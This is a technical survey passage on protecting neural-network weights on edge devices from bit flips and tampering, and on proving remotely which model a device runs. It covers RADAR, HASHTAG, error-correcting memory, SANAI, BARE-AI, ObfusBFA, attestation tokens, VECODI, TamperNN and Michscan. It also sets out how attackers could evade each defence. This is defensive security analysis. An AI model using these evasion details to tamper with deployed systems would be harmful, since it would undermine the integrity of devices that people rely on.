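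Small microcontrollers generally cannot run a hypervisor. The VECODI paper warns that putting a full inference engine, such as TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers, in the Secure World makes the trusted part too large. A developer can instead keep only the keys, the signature check and the code that writes to flash in the Secure World. A bug in the engine could still produce wrong answers, but an attacker who exploited it could not alter the stored model.

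## Checking weights in memory while the model runs

A check at load shows only that the weights were correct at that moment. A camera or robot may then run for months without reloading its model. During that time, a fault, ageing memory or an attack can change the copy in RAM while the stored file is unchanged. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) showed on embedded GPU boards that physical faults can cause such changes. Verified storage such as dm-verity would not detect them.

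### Repeated hashing

The simplest defence is to rehash the weights in memory at intervals and compare the results with the signed reference hashes. Hashing a large model is slow, so a device may check only a tenth of the blocks each time.

If the device checks a random tenth of the weight blocks each time, each check has a 90 per cent chance of missing a single changed block. The chance that k checks all miss it is 0.9^k, which is 35 per cent after 10 checks and about 10 per cent after 22. Checking the tenths in turn always finds the block within 10 checks, and after 5.5 on average.

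But a fixed order is predictable, so an attacker who can both make and undo changes could alter a block just after its check and restore it before the next. Shuffling the order every round makes this harder, and a lasting change is still found within 19 checks. The longest delay occurs when a block changes just after the tenth containing it is checked first in one round, and that tenth is checked last in the next.

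Checking weights in memory can take very little processor time. At the 1 MB per second assumed earlier for a microcontroller, hashing a tenth of the person detector's 291 KiB model takes about 0.03 seconds, or 0.05 per cent of the processor's time if done once a minute. But at that rate, checking the whole model takes ten minutes, so a camera that processes one picture a second could analyse 600 pictures with an altered network before the check found the change.

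### RADAR: two bits for each group of weights

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, point out that attacks on a running model can get round periodic checks. Their scheme checks the weights at every inference, as the processor fetches them from main memory. To make this fast enough, it reduces each group of weights to a signature of only two bits. (This is a short checksum, not a digital signature.)

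RADAR mainly looks for flips of the top bit of an 8-bit weight. In 100 simulated attacks of ten flips each, the attack chose the top bit for all 1,000 flips in one network and for 913 of 1,000 in ResNet-18. Such a flip changes the weight by 128, so RADAR adds up the weights in a group to get a sum M and stores

A = ⌊M ÷ 256⌋ mod 2 and B = ⌊M ÷ 128⌋ mod 2,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod 2 gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. The table shows a group of four weights.

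| Change | Weights | Sum | A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, −20, 45, 10 | 38 | 0, 0 |
| Top bit of the first weight | −125, −20, 45, 10 | −90 | 1, 1 |
| Top bits of the first two weights | −125, 108, 45, 10 | 38 | 0, 0 |

The two flips in the last row cancel, so they leave the plain sum unchanged. RADAR therefore uses a secret key to decide which weights to negate before adding. If the key negates the second weight, the original sum is 78 and the altered sum is −178, which changes the signature from 0, 0 to 1, 0. An attacker without the key cannot tell which pairs will cancel, although two top-bit flips in one group still have an even chance of cancelling. RADAR also builds each group from weights that are far apart in memory, so two flips are less likely to fall in the same group.

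RADAR detected about 96 per cent of bit flips in ResNet-18. The signatures for groups of 512 weights took up 5.6 KB, small enough for on-chip memory, and checking them added 1.83 per cent to inference time in a simulation of an eight-core Arm processor. Standard 13-bit checksums for the same groups took up 36.4 KB and added almost 10 per cent.

When a signature does not match, RADAR sets the whole group to zero. Most weights are close to zero anyway, so this does less harm than leaving one very large weight in place. Ten flips had lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.79 to 0.18 per cent. Zeroing the damaged groups raised it to 60.69 per cent with groups of 512 weights and 66.33 per cent with groups of 128. (The paper's abstract claims more than 69 per cent, which its detailed results for ten flips do not support.)

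An attacker who knows the scheme can flip the second-highest bit of a weight instead of the top bit. In ResNet-20, a small network for CIFAR-10, the attacker would need about 30 of these flips to do as much damage as ten top-bit flips. Li and colleagues propose a third signature bit to detect flips of the second-highest bit.

### HASHTAG: hashing only the most sensitive layers

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) stores one 8-bit hash per layer and checks only the layers an attacker is most likely to target. It finds these layers by estimating how much the network's error would grow if each weight changed sign.

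HASHTAG uses the Pearson hash, which relies on a table T containing the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. For each weight x, the device combines x with the current hash h and looks up the result:

new h = T[h ⊕ x].

No number appears twice in the table, so a change to one weight always changes the final hash. If several weights change, there is a 1 in 256 chance that a later change cancels an earlier one.

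The researchers attacked each of six networks 50 times. Hashing between one and five layers was enough to detect every attack. MobileNetV2, which has 53 layers, needed five; hashing only three detected 96.2 per cent. There were no false alarms, because unchanged weights always give the same hash. On a Jetson TX2 board the check took between 0.1 and 1.8 milliseconds, less than 1 per cent of the inference time on the board's GPU, and the stored data took up at most 1.3 KB.

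These results depend on the attacker targeting the layers that the device checks. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers these are, but the attack they tested did not try to avoid them. An attacker who flipped bits only in the other layers would escape detection, although doing the same damage there would probably take more flips. Hashing every layer would detect these flips too, but would require more computation.

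The Pearson hash is also not cryptographic. Someone who knew the table and the order in which the weights are hashed could work out a second change to the weights that cancels the first one's effect on the hash, so HASHTAG keeps the order secret.

The paper reports that HASHTAG's overhead is 175 to 183 times smaller than RADAR's, but the comparison is skewed in HASHTAG's favor. Overhead is measured as a share of inference time, and ResNet-18 took 20.9 seconds on the Jetson's main processor in HASHTAG's test but about 3.3 seconds in RADAR's simulation. The same checking time would therefore be a smaller share for HASHTAG. HASHTAG also checked only seven of ResNet-18's 21 layers, whereas RADAR checked them all.

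### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with every word of data and uses them to repair errors. A small example has four data bits, 1011, in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word. The memory sets the check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

- group 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- group 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
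- group 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The stored word is 0110011. If the bit in position 6 flips, groups 2 and 4 become odd. Adding their numbers gives 6, so the memory flips the bit in position 6 back. But if the bits in positions 6 and 7 both flip, only group 1 becomes odd. The memory then flips the bit in position 1, which was right, and leaves three wrong bits.

Adding a check bit over the whole word lets the memory detect two errors, but not repair them. A common version uses 8 check bits for 64 data bits, which takes 12.5 per cent more memory. Three errors in one word can again look like a single error and lead to a false repair.

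This works well against accidental faults, which are usually scattered, but an attacker can cluster the flips. A 64-bit word holds eight 8-bit weights, so three flips among eight neighbouring weights may be enough to defeat the code. Yan and colleagues note that advanced Rowhammer attacks have already bypassed error-correcting memory. Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) explain in *BARE-AI* that resisting clustered flips requires stronger codes, and that the number of check bits grows roughly in proportion to the number of errors they can correct. By their formula, correcting four errors in 64 data bits could take 28 check bits, or 44 per cent more memory.

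Error-correcting memory has one advantage over RADAR and HASHTAG in that it protects everything stored in it, including the network's code, the runtime and the operating system.

### SANAI: check bits hidden in the weights

SANAI, which Rahaman and colleagues published in November 2026, stores strong error correction inside the model itself and so needs no extra memory. It works as follows:

1. A program flips 2 per cent of the bits in one layer at a time and measures how far accuracy falls. It selects the most sensitive layers for protection, up to a limit that is usually between 10 and 40 per cent of the weights.
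2. It takes the most significant bits of each weight in those layers, usually the top three or four, and computes check bits, also called parity, with a BCH code. Codes of this family can correct several errors per codeword, which is a group of data bits with its check bits. The stronger of SANAI's two codes adds 88 check bits to every 48 data bits and corrects up to 12 errors. The lighter one adds 32 to every 96 and corrects four.
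3. It hides the check bits in the low-order bits of weights in the less sensitive layers, called carriers.
4. A secret key controls how it writes them. In the simplest version, the program combines each check bit with a key-dependent bit by XOR and stores the result in the lowest bit of a weight. Anyone who reads these bits without the key gets noise.
5. The key also shuffles the protected weights among the codewords, so that neighbours in memory rarely share one.
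6. When the device reads the model, it uses the key to recover the check bits and repairs the protected bits.

The carrier weights limit how much of a model SANAI can protect. When it protects three bits per weight, 16 weights supply the 48 data bits and need 88 check bits, or 5.5 check bits per weight. A carrier weight holds up to five check bits, so each protected weight needs 1.1 carriers. SANAI can therefore protect at most 1 ÷ 2.1, or 48 per cent, of the weights without storing check bits in the protected layers.

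ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.1 to 93.1 per cent when random errors affected 12 per cent of the bits in its protected layers. At the same error rate, accuracy fell further for EfficientNet-B0, from 62.9 to 53.2 per cent on CIFAR-100, and for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, from 85.6 to 77.9 per cent on ImageNet.

The language models were tested only up to 8 per cent. Their results are given as perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose only slightly, from 7.72 to 7.74, but the much smaller GPT-2's rose from 43 to 1,909.

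These tests assume that errors occur only in the protected layers, not in the layers that carry the check bits. This assumption matters a great deal at high error rates. At an error rate of 12 per cent, the 48 data bits of a codeword contain about six errors on average, which the stronger code can correct. If the 88 check bits had errors at the same rate, the codeword would contain about 16 on average, more than the code's limit of 12.

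Rahaman and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 with errors in every layer. At a 12 per cent error rate, the protected model scored 89.3 per cent and an unprotected copy scored 10.8 per cent. The protected model's loss was smaller than those averages suggest. Assuming clean carriers is reasonable for an attack on one region of memory, but harder to justify for radiation or ageing, which can affect any part of the chip.

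The shuffling greatly improves protection against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip but does not know the key. In the 500-flip attack on ResNet-18 described earlier, 22 codewords had more errors than the lighter code could correct without shuffling, and one had 14. With shuffling, the same flips caused at most three errors in any codeword, and accuracy recovered from 10.1 to 94.9 per cent. An attacker who obtains the key can still concentrate more errors in chosen codewords than the code can correct.

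The protection fails if the attacker damages layers that SANAI did not select. When the researchers attacked ResNet-18 on ImageNet with 500 flips, the code repaired every protected weight, but accuracy stayed at 1.5 per cent because 90 per cent of the model had no protection. Against the ten-flip attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, protecting 10 or 20 per cent of the weights did not help because the attacked layer was left out. Protecting 30 per cent covered that layer, and the model recovered completely.

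Rahaman and colleagues designed SANAI, a circuit that checks blocks of 16 weights on their way from memory to a small accelerator. It stores 14 check bits in the lowest bits of each block and detects any single bit flip without slowing inference. When it finds an error, it raises a flag, and software has to make the repair. Its often-quoted chip area of 0.41 per cent therefore covers detection only. A circuit that also corrected errors would need a 140 KB buffer and would make a false repair in 44 to 47 per cent of blocks with too many errors to correct.

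### BARE-AI: monitoring the network's behaviour

BARE-AI, from October 2026, checks each layer's outputs rather than the weights. During inference, hardware counters in the accelerator record statistics of these outputs, such as their average, their spread and the share that are close to zero. A small classifier compares the statistics with a profile of the undamaged network and labels them normal or abnormal.

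BARE-AI's detection rates were mostly above 90 per cent for image networks and between 74 and 95 per cent for language models. It detected a single random bit flip in 91.3 per cent of trials. The rate fell to between 70 and 75 per cent for flips in the fraction bits of floating-point weights, but these flips do the least damage. It detected attacks designed to keep the measurements looking normal at least 93.8 per cent of the time.

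Unlike a hash, BARE-AI can raise an alarm when the weights have not changed. False-alarm rates were mostly around 3 to 4 per cent. If a rate of 3 per cent applied to every inference, a camera processing one picture a second would raise about 2,600 false alarms a day. The device would need to wait for repeated alarms before acting, or hash the weights after each one. Inputs that differ from those used to build the profile, such as pictures taken in fog, might trigger more false alarms. Rahaman and colleagues leave testing such inputs to future work.

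To repair a network, BARE-AI finds the layers with the most unusual outputs and resets any extreme weight in them to the layer's average. After 15 flips, this raised ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 0.1 to 67.4 per cent, close to its original 69.8. After 100 flips, it raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy only from 22 to 27 per cent, far below its original 67.3.

Some of the repair results conflict. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one table shows accuracy rising from 29.3 to 46.9 per cent after repair. For the same network and the same accuracy after attack, another table gives a recovery figure of 94.1 per cent, which is higher than the undamaged network's 93.1 per cent.

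The monitor adds less than 4 per cent to the accelerator's area, about 2.5 per cent to its energy use and about 10 per cent to inference time. With only 20 counters, the delay falls to 6.3 per cent and the detection rate is 93.6 per cent. These overheads stay the same however many bits an attacker flips. The overheads and detection rates come from different versions of the design, though. The researchers measured detection on a workstation GPU, using a large classifier and simulated counters, but estimated the overheads for a much smaller classifier on a chip. Nobody has yet shown that the version for the smaller classifier detects attacks equally well.

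### ObfusBFA and the protection of code

RADAR, HASHTAG and SANAI protect only weights, and the BARE-AI tests flipped only weights. None of these results shows protection against the attacks on compiled code described earlier.

Yan and colleagues claim that ObfusBFA protects weights, compiled networks and shared mathematical libraries against bit-flip attacks. It moves important bits to unpredictable places. It adds layers and neurons to the network that do not affect the result. It also adds random numbers of instructions to the code that do nothing except shift the instructions after them. An attacker who has worked out which bits to flip from the original version will flip different bits instead, which is usually harmless.

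In the tests on code, ObfusBFA worked against both published attacks. For three networks compiled with TVM, flipping the known vulnerable bits lowered average accuracy to between 17 and 21 per cent. After ObfusBFA moved those bits, flips at the old positions caused no loss of accuracy. The change in running time ranged from a 0.6 per cent decrease to a 4.5 per cent increase, and the networks' files grew by up to 10.7 per cent. When the attacker flipped a wider range of bits around each old position, accuracy still did not fall, but more runs crashed or timed out.

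The results for weights varied more. One attack that makes the model misclassify chosen pictures still succeeded 21.4 per cent of the time against ResNet-32, down from 99.7 per cent.

The evidence only partly supports ObfusBFA's claim to cover code. Its search for vulnerable code examines only conditional jumps, the instructions that choose between two paths. The TVM tests covered 72 to 112 vulnerable bits per network, but Chen and colleagues found more than 16,000 on average, including bits that changed where a program wrote its results. Different networks and TVM versions may explain part of the gap. ObfusBFA also inserts some instructions at random elsewhere, which would move many of the other bits, but the tests do not show how well this protects them.

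ObfusBFA also assumes that the attacker cannot read the altered code. Linux often lets other programs read a shared library, and an attacker who can read it can search the altered code for weak points. Yan and colleagues suggest generating a new version about every ten minutes, which takes less than a second on their server.

That is difficult to combine with signed software, because each new version has a different hash and the developer's signature no longer matches. The device would need its own compiler and a key to sign the results, and an attacker who took over either could install any code. A developer could instead sign a different version for each device, but those versions would stay fixed until the next update.

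Moving bits neither detects nor repairs anything. It gives no protection against accidental faults, since they were random to begin with.

### Comparing the defences

The costs in the table come from different devices and networks, so they show only rough magnitudes.

| Defence | Covers | Detects or repairs | Cost | Attacker who knows the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated hashing | Weights and code, if the developer includes both | Detects, after a delay | 0.05% of processor time in the microcontroller example | Can act between checks, but cannot forge a match |
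| RADAR | 8-bit weights | Detects, then sets damaged groups to zero | 5.6 KB and 1.8% more time for ResNet-18 | Can avoid the top bit, at the price of more flips |
| HASHTAG | Weights in selected layers | Detects | Up to 1.3 KB and less than 1% more time | Can attack the unchecked layers |
| Error-correcting memory | Everything in the memory | Repairs one error per word and detects two | 12.5% more memory | Can put three or more flips in one word |
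| SANAI | The top bits of weights in selected layers | Detects and repairs | No extra memory; 0.41% more chip area for detection | Can attack unprotected layers, or overload codewords if the key leaks |
| BARE-AI | Weights, judged by their effects | Detects, with partial repair | Under 4% more area and 6 to 10% more time | Still detected in at least 93.8% of tests |
| ObfusBFA | Weights and some code | Neither | Up to about 7% more time in the reported tests | Has to guess or read the new layout |

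Repeated hashing is the easiest protection to add for code. The tested code of the compiled ResNet-50 described earlier is only about 39 KB. At the 332 MB per second measured on a workstation processor, hashing it would take about a tenth of a millisecond, so a fast device could do it before every inference. Hashing the mathematical library in the ObfusBFA tests, which was roughly 12.7 MB, would take about 0.04 seconds at the same speed, so a check every few seconds is more suitable.

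A device should also use a full hash to check the biases and other high-precision values, because random flips do the most damage there. RADAR's signatures and SANAI's code are designed for weights stored as small integers. The high-precision values take up few bits, so a device can check them far more often than the rest of the model.

Every check needs a safe place for its reference values and keys. RADAR and HASHTAG keep theirs in on-chip memory, which Rowhammer does not affect. The checking code needs similar protection.

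If a block of weights fails its check, the device can reload the weights from verified storage and repeat the inference. If the same block fails again soon after, the cause may be a faulty memory cell or a continuing attack. Loading the model at a different address would avoid the faulty cell, but under a continuing attack the device may have to stop relying on the model until someone has inspected it.

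## Proving to an outside party which model a device runs

The checks described so far all happen on the device. A security company that receives "no person" from a camera in a customer's warehouse cannot watch those checks, so it needs evidence that it can examine from a distance. It may want support for three different claims:

1. The device holds the released model.
2. That model produced this output.
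3. The output answers a real input, such as the scene now in front of the camera.

Which model a device stores, whether that model produced a given answer and where the input came from need separate proof. A camera can hold the right model in flash while malware makes up its answers, and the right model can correctly describe a picture from last week. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses separate signed statements for the model, the inputs and the inference. The statement about the inputs fixes them before the computation starts but does not show where they came from.

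### Remote attestation

Remote attestation addresses the first claim. In its basic form it has four steps:

1. The verifier, which is the party that wants the evidence, sends the device a challenge. This is usually a nonce, a random number that the verifier has never used before.
2. The device's root of trust measures the software, which means that it hashes it.
3. The root of trust signs the measurement together with the challenge, or computes a MAC over both, using a key that belongs to this device.
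4. The verifier checks the signature or MAC, confirms that the reply contains its own challenge, and compares the measurement with a reference value from the developer.

Without the challenge, malware could save a reply from a time when the device was healthy and send it again later.

A device often takes the measurement long before the challenge arrives. The IETF's *PSA Attestation Token* (2024) describes a bootloader that measures each piece of software at start-up and stores the results in secure memory. A service in the secure part of the chip later uses that record to answer requests. If a camera has run for six months without restarting, its reply has a new signature, but the measurement is six months old.

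PSA, or Platform Security Architecture, is Arm's family of security specifications for device and chip makers. *Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token*, by Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues, gives the published version of the format. That format builds on a more general one for signed statements about devices, which *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues (2025), defines as a proposed internet standard. Neither format is specific to neural networks.

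### An attestation token for models

*Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* pairs the platform token with a second token that describes the model. The chip maker's key signs the platform token, and a key from the device maker or another party signs the model token. The model token includes a hash of the platform token, so nobody can combine a healthy device's platform token with a model token from another device. The researchers tried this on an STM32H573I board, which has an Arm Cortex-M33 processor with TrustZone.

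| Group | Fields in the model token |
|---|---|
| Request | The verifier's challenge and a hash of the requester's public key |
| Identity | The model's name, version and publisher |
| Measurement | A hash of the model file combined with a nonce |
| Training | The dataset and the date of the last update |
| Performance | Accuracy, memory use and inference time |
| Format | The shapes of inputs and outputs, and the method of quantisation |
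| Software | The framework, the runtime and the operations it supports |
| Architecture (optional) | A description of every layer |

The developer prepares most of the token on another computer, and the device fills in the hashes and the signature during attestation. The accuracy figure is therefore the publisher's statement about earlier tests, not a measurement by the device. If a build script combined a new model with an old token template, the token would contain the correct hash but the accuracy figure for a different model.

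On this board the model is part of the firmware, so the platform token's hash of the application already covers it. The second token is still useful because it lets a verifier recognise the model without a reference hash for every firmware version that contains it.

The two tokens together take up 1,084 bytes, and the device produces them in 27.8 milliseconds. The test network detects unusual machine sounds. Describing its layers raises the model token from 537 bytes to 4,218, or to 9,468 if the field names are text instead of numbers. For a Visual Wake Words classifier, the description brings the token to about 55 KB. Attestation with these additions can take up to six times as long as an inference, which the researchers put at 15 to 20 milliseconds.

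The 27.8-millisecond figure applies when the device reports a hash that the maker stored during manufacture and does not hash the model itself. The reply shows which model the maker installed, but the claim that the device still has that model depends on secure boot.

Hashing the file on request gives better evidence, but it relies on the application outside the secure part to handle the requests and pass the model to the secure part in 12 KB pieces. Malware that took over this application after start-up could run an altered model and pass on a genuine copy for hashing. The platform token would not reveal this if its measurements date from start-up. A safer design would have the secure part read the model directly from the flash addresses that the runtime uses.

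The token's hash covers the model first and the nonce second. Because SHA-256 processes data in sequence, malware could save its internal state, which takes less than 100 bytes, after the last byte of the model and finish the calculation for any later nonce. Putting the nonce first would force the device to process the whole model again for each request.

### Proof of execution with VECODI

The second claim needs a proof of execution. VECODI, by Kiri and colleagues, for example, attaches a proof to each result that ties it to a completed run of the inference code. It works on microcontrollers with TrustZone-M, the version of TrustZone for small chips.

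The inference code stays in the Normal World, with the ordinary software, and the Secure World guards it. This works because the Secure World can change which regions of memory belong to which world while the device is running. Kiri and colleagues use this as follows:

1. During manufacture, the Secure World stores a hash that identifies the inference code and the model, along with the keys it will need.
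2. At the start of a session, the Secure World recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored value. It marks the code and the model as secure memory and decrypts any layers that the developer wants to keep secret.
3. A user sends a signed request with a counter value. The Secure World checks the signature and the counter.
4. The Secure World turns off interrupts, the signals that make a processor switch to another task. It then returns the code and the model to the Normal World and starts the inference.
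5. When the inference ends, the Secure World erases its temporary data, locks the code and the model again, and signs the proof.

The chip has a single processor core, so with interrupts off, no other software can run during an inference. The memory is locked at all other times. The inference code never has the privileges of the Secure World, so a bug in it cannot expose the device's signing key.

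The signature covers the code, the model's identifier, the request's settings, the output, the counter value and the model owner's public key. If malware later changes the output from "person" to "no person", the signature no longer matches. The verifier can also detect an old proof by its counter value and a proof from a different model by its identifier. The verifier does not need to see the picture, which matters for medical monitors and home cameras.

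Kiri and colleagues ran a 76 KB image classifier on a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q board. They compared the amount of trusted code in their design with the amount in a design that puts all the inference code in the Secure World. The second design would not fit in the board's 64 KB of secure memory, so they timed a version of it running in the Normal World.

| | Comparison design | VECODI |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted code | 34,865 lines | 1,523 lines (95.64% less) |
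| One inference | 1,160.93 ms | 1,161.76 ms (0.83 ms or 0.07% more) |
| Signing the result | 230.38 ms | 230.38 ms |
| Starting a session | Not reported | 76.57 ms |

The 1,523 lines make up the four functions that VECODI adds on the device. They do not include Trusted Firmware-M, the security layer that these functions extend, so the whole Secure World is larger. The trusted code stays the same size when a developer changes the network or the sensor.

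The overhead of 0.07 per cent excludes the signature because the comparison design also needs one. If a device signs nothing today, adding VECODI would increase the time to produce each result by about 231 milliseconds, or 20 per cent. The device also ignores interrupts for more than a second during each inference. This is acceptable for a doorbell but not for a robot that has to adjust its motors many times a second. Kiri and colleagues suggest combining VECODI with an existing method that permits interrupts, but have not built the combined system.

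VECODI assumes that the model's provider writes correct inference code. If the code has a bug that an attacker can exploit, the proofs may cover wrong results. VECODI also assumes that the Secure World's code has no vulnerabilities and that secure boot protects it at start-up. The design does not defend against injected faults or changes to the hardware.

The exclusion of faults matters for weights in RAM because the Secure World checks the model when a session starts and does not hash it again before each inference. A bit that flips after the check can affect an output that still receives a valid proof. Starting a new session regularly would limit how long such an error could last. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the hash covers the encrypted layers. An implementation should include them, because an attacker can alter encrypted weights without knowing the key.

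### Whether the input was real

VECODI partly supports the third claim by putting the sensor's driver in the guarded code. The same uninterrupted run reads the sensor and performs the inference, so malware in the ordinary software cannot substitute a stored picture.

This protection covers data only once it enters the chip. In Kiri and colleagues' timing test, the code read a picture from flash. In their case study, it received pictures from a camera over a serial cable, and anyone who can reach such a cable can connect another source. A camera that signed its pictures would close this gap, but it would be a second device with a key to protect.

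Neither measure helps if someone hangs a large photograph of the empty warehouse in front of the lens. The guarded code reads the genuine camera, the released model correctly finds nobody in the photograph, and every statement in the proof is true, but the company still wrongly concludes that the warehouse is empty. Detecting the photograph requires evidence about the scene. For example, a depth sensor would register a flat sheet, or the company could switch on a lamp at random moments and check whether the picture changes.

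VECODI's counter shows the order of the proofs but not when the device made them. If the company signs its own requests, it knows that the inference came after the request. If somebody else signs them, that person could obtain a proof while the warehouse is empty and present it later, as long as the proof's counter value is still the next one the company expects.

### TamperNN

Attestation and VECODI need suitable chip hardware and specially written software, and many devices already in use have neither. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) uses only a device's ordinary function of taking an input and returning a label.

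Before release, the developer runs a set of test inputs, called markers, through the model and records the answers. The developer later sends the same markers to the device, and any different answer indicates that the model has changed. Le Merrer and Trédan compare four kinds of marker:

- Ordinary pictures from a test set.
- Pictures in which every pixel is black or white at random. Training hardly constrains the model's answers to such pictures, so a small change in the weights can easily alter them.
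- Test pictures whose label changes when the developer adds a small random amount to every weight.
- Test pictures that the developer has adjusted until they lie just across the boundary between two answers.

Suppose an alteration changes the answers to a share p of the possible markers. If the markers react independently, the chance that s of them all miss the alteration is (1 − p)^s. For 99 per cent confidence this has to be at most 0.01, so

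s ≥ log 0.01 ÷ log(1 − p).

The developer needs 7 markers when p = 0.5 and 459 when p = 0.01. The table applies the formula to some of the results for networks that read handwritten digits.

| Alteration | Markers | Share that changed answer | Markers needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Ordinary pictures | 5.2% | 86 |
| Backdoor | Random black and white pixels | 45.6% | 8 |
| Retraining on 300 pictures | Ordinary pictures | About 1% | 459 |
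| Retraining on 300 pictures | Pictures sensitive to changed weights | About 50% | 7 |
| Setting small weights to zero | Pictures near a boundary | 79.1% | 3 |

No kind of marker was best for every network. Pictures sensitive to changed weights worked well on a simple network but poorly on one with recurrent layers, where pictures near a decision boundary worked much better. Le Merrer and Trédan also set small weights to zero in five large image classifiers, and the classifiers' answers changed up to 15 times as often for sensitive pictures as for ordinary ones.

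Very small alterations can leave every marker's answer unchanged. In one digit network, zeroing only the weights below 0.004 changed the accuracy by 0.02 per cent but did not change the answer to any of the 100 markers. Zeroing only those below 0.003 did not change even the accuracy on the whole test set. A backdoor that needs only one flipped bit, like the one described earlier, might also go undetected.

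TamperNN gives no false alarms if the model always returns the same label for the same input. On edge devices, however, the rounding differences between compilers described earlier can change the label of a marker near a boundary. The developer should therefore record the markers' labels using the final file on the same type of hardware, and again after each update.

The markers have to stay secret, because software that has a copy of them can return the recorded answers. Secrecy may not be enough. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) show in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that more sensitive test inputs are easier to tell from ordinary ones, so a dishonest operator may recognise a test and hide the alteration.

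The developer also needs a way to send pictures to the device. A phone app may offer one, but a camera that accepts pictures only from its own lens does not. Showing the camera a marker on a screen would change the marker's pixels. VECODI reads the sensor directly, so it would block TamperNN in the same way.

### Michscan

A processor's power consumption depends slightly on the numbers it is handling. In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak (2025) use this to check a model without looking at its weights or answers. The method is meant for buyers of licensed models whose owners keep the weights secret.

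The buyer first makes a reference in a trusted place. The device processes the same test input 500 times while a circuit records the voltage across a small resistor in the power supply. A filter removes most of the noise. One recording, called a trace, becomes the template. The buyer calculates how closely each of the other 499 traces resembles the template, which gives the device's normal range of variation.

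To check the model later, the buyer records five more traces with the same input and calculates their similarity to the template. The Mann–Whitney U test then ranks the five new values among the 499 old ones. If nothing has changed, the new values should fall anywhere in the order, and the chance that all five come last is about 1 in 266 billion. Paul and Zuzak raise an alarm when the calculated probability falls below 1 in 100,000.

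The Michscan paper tested four small networks, including a Visual Wake Words classifier, on an STM32F303RC microcontroller. For each network, it used 100 altered versions of three kinds and 100 runs of the unaltered model. The table totals the results for the four networks when Michscan measured only the last layer.

| | Three traces | Five traces |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models detected | 282 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
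| Models retrained on wrong labels detected | 219 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| Models with flipped bits detected | 67 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| False alarms on unaltered models | 205 of 400 | 0 of 400 |

Ten traces gave the same perfect results as five. Paul and Zuzak's totals of 2,400 detected alterations and 800 correct results for unaltered models combine both sets of results. In a separate test on a digit classifier, Michscan detected all 100 versions in which a single bit had changed.

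The results for three traces are a reason for caution, because the test gave a false alarm in 51 per cent of cases. Paul and Zuzak explain this by the test's recommended minimum of five measurements, but a valid test with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 should seldom give a false alarm however few traces it uses. Something in those runs did not fit the test's assumptions, and the paper does not show why two more traces would remove the problem completely. Even with no false alarms in 400 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75 per cent, so a device that ran the check every hour could raise slightly more than one false alarm a week.

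Michscan also cannot tell an altered model from a change in the hardware or its surroundings. If a camera's power supply ages or the weather turns cold, all the new traces may shift together, and the tiny probabilities from the statistical test do not account for such a shift. Paul and Zuzak acknowledge this limit but report no tests at different temperatures.

A check with one input can detect a change to the model only if the change affects the calculation for that input. If an attacker changes a weight in an early layer, and the test input happens to multiply that weight by zero, the later layers work with the same numbers as before and a check of the last layer would find nothing. Using several test inputs would reduce this risk, but the buyer would need a template for each.

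Each device needs its own template, and the buyer has to make a new one after every model update. In the experiments, the microcontroller's software also cooperated by sending a signal before and after each layer to show when to record. Paul and Zuzak describe ways to find the right moment from the power consumption instead, but did not use them in these tests.

### Comparing the four methods

| Method | What the verifier must hold | What it must trust on the device | Who can defeat it |
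|---|---|---|---|
| Model attestation token | Public keys for both tokens and the model's reference hash | Secure boot, the secure part, and the application that supplies the model for hashing | Malware that takes over the application after start-up |
| VECODI | The device's public key, the identities of the right code and model, and the expected counter value | The Secure World, the inference code and the chip's memory protection | Someone who exploits a bug in the inference code, injects faults or controls what the sensor sees |
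| TamperNN | Secret markers and their correct answers | Software that treats markers like any other input | An operator who recognises the markers and answers them with the original model |
| Michscan | The test input, and a template and normal range for this device | The circuit that measures the power | Someone who controls that circuit, or software that runs the original model whenever the test input arrives |

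TamperNN and Michscan check the model only while it processes the markers or the test input, so they do not show that the right model produced any ordinary output. Of the four methods, only VECODI shows this. A company that has to answer for individual results, such as a medical alarm, needs VECODI or something like it, and must choose a chip that supports it before building the device.

TamperNN is the easiest to add to devices already in use because it needs no new hardware. If the developer provides a separate, clearly marked way to submit test pictures, it is also useful alongside VECODI, because a physical fault that VECODI's proofs would not reveal can still change the model's answer to a marker.
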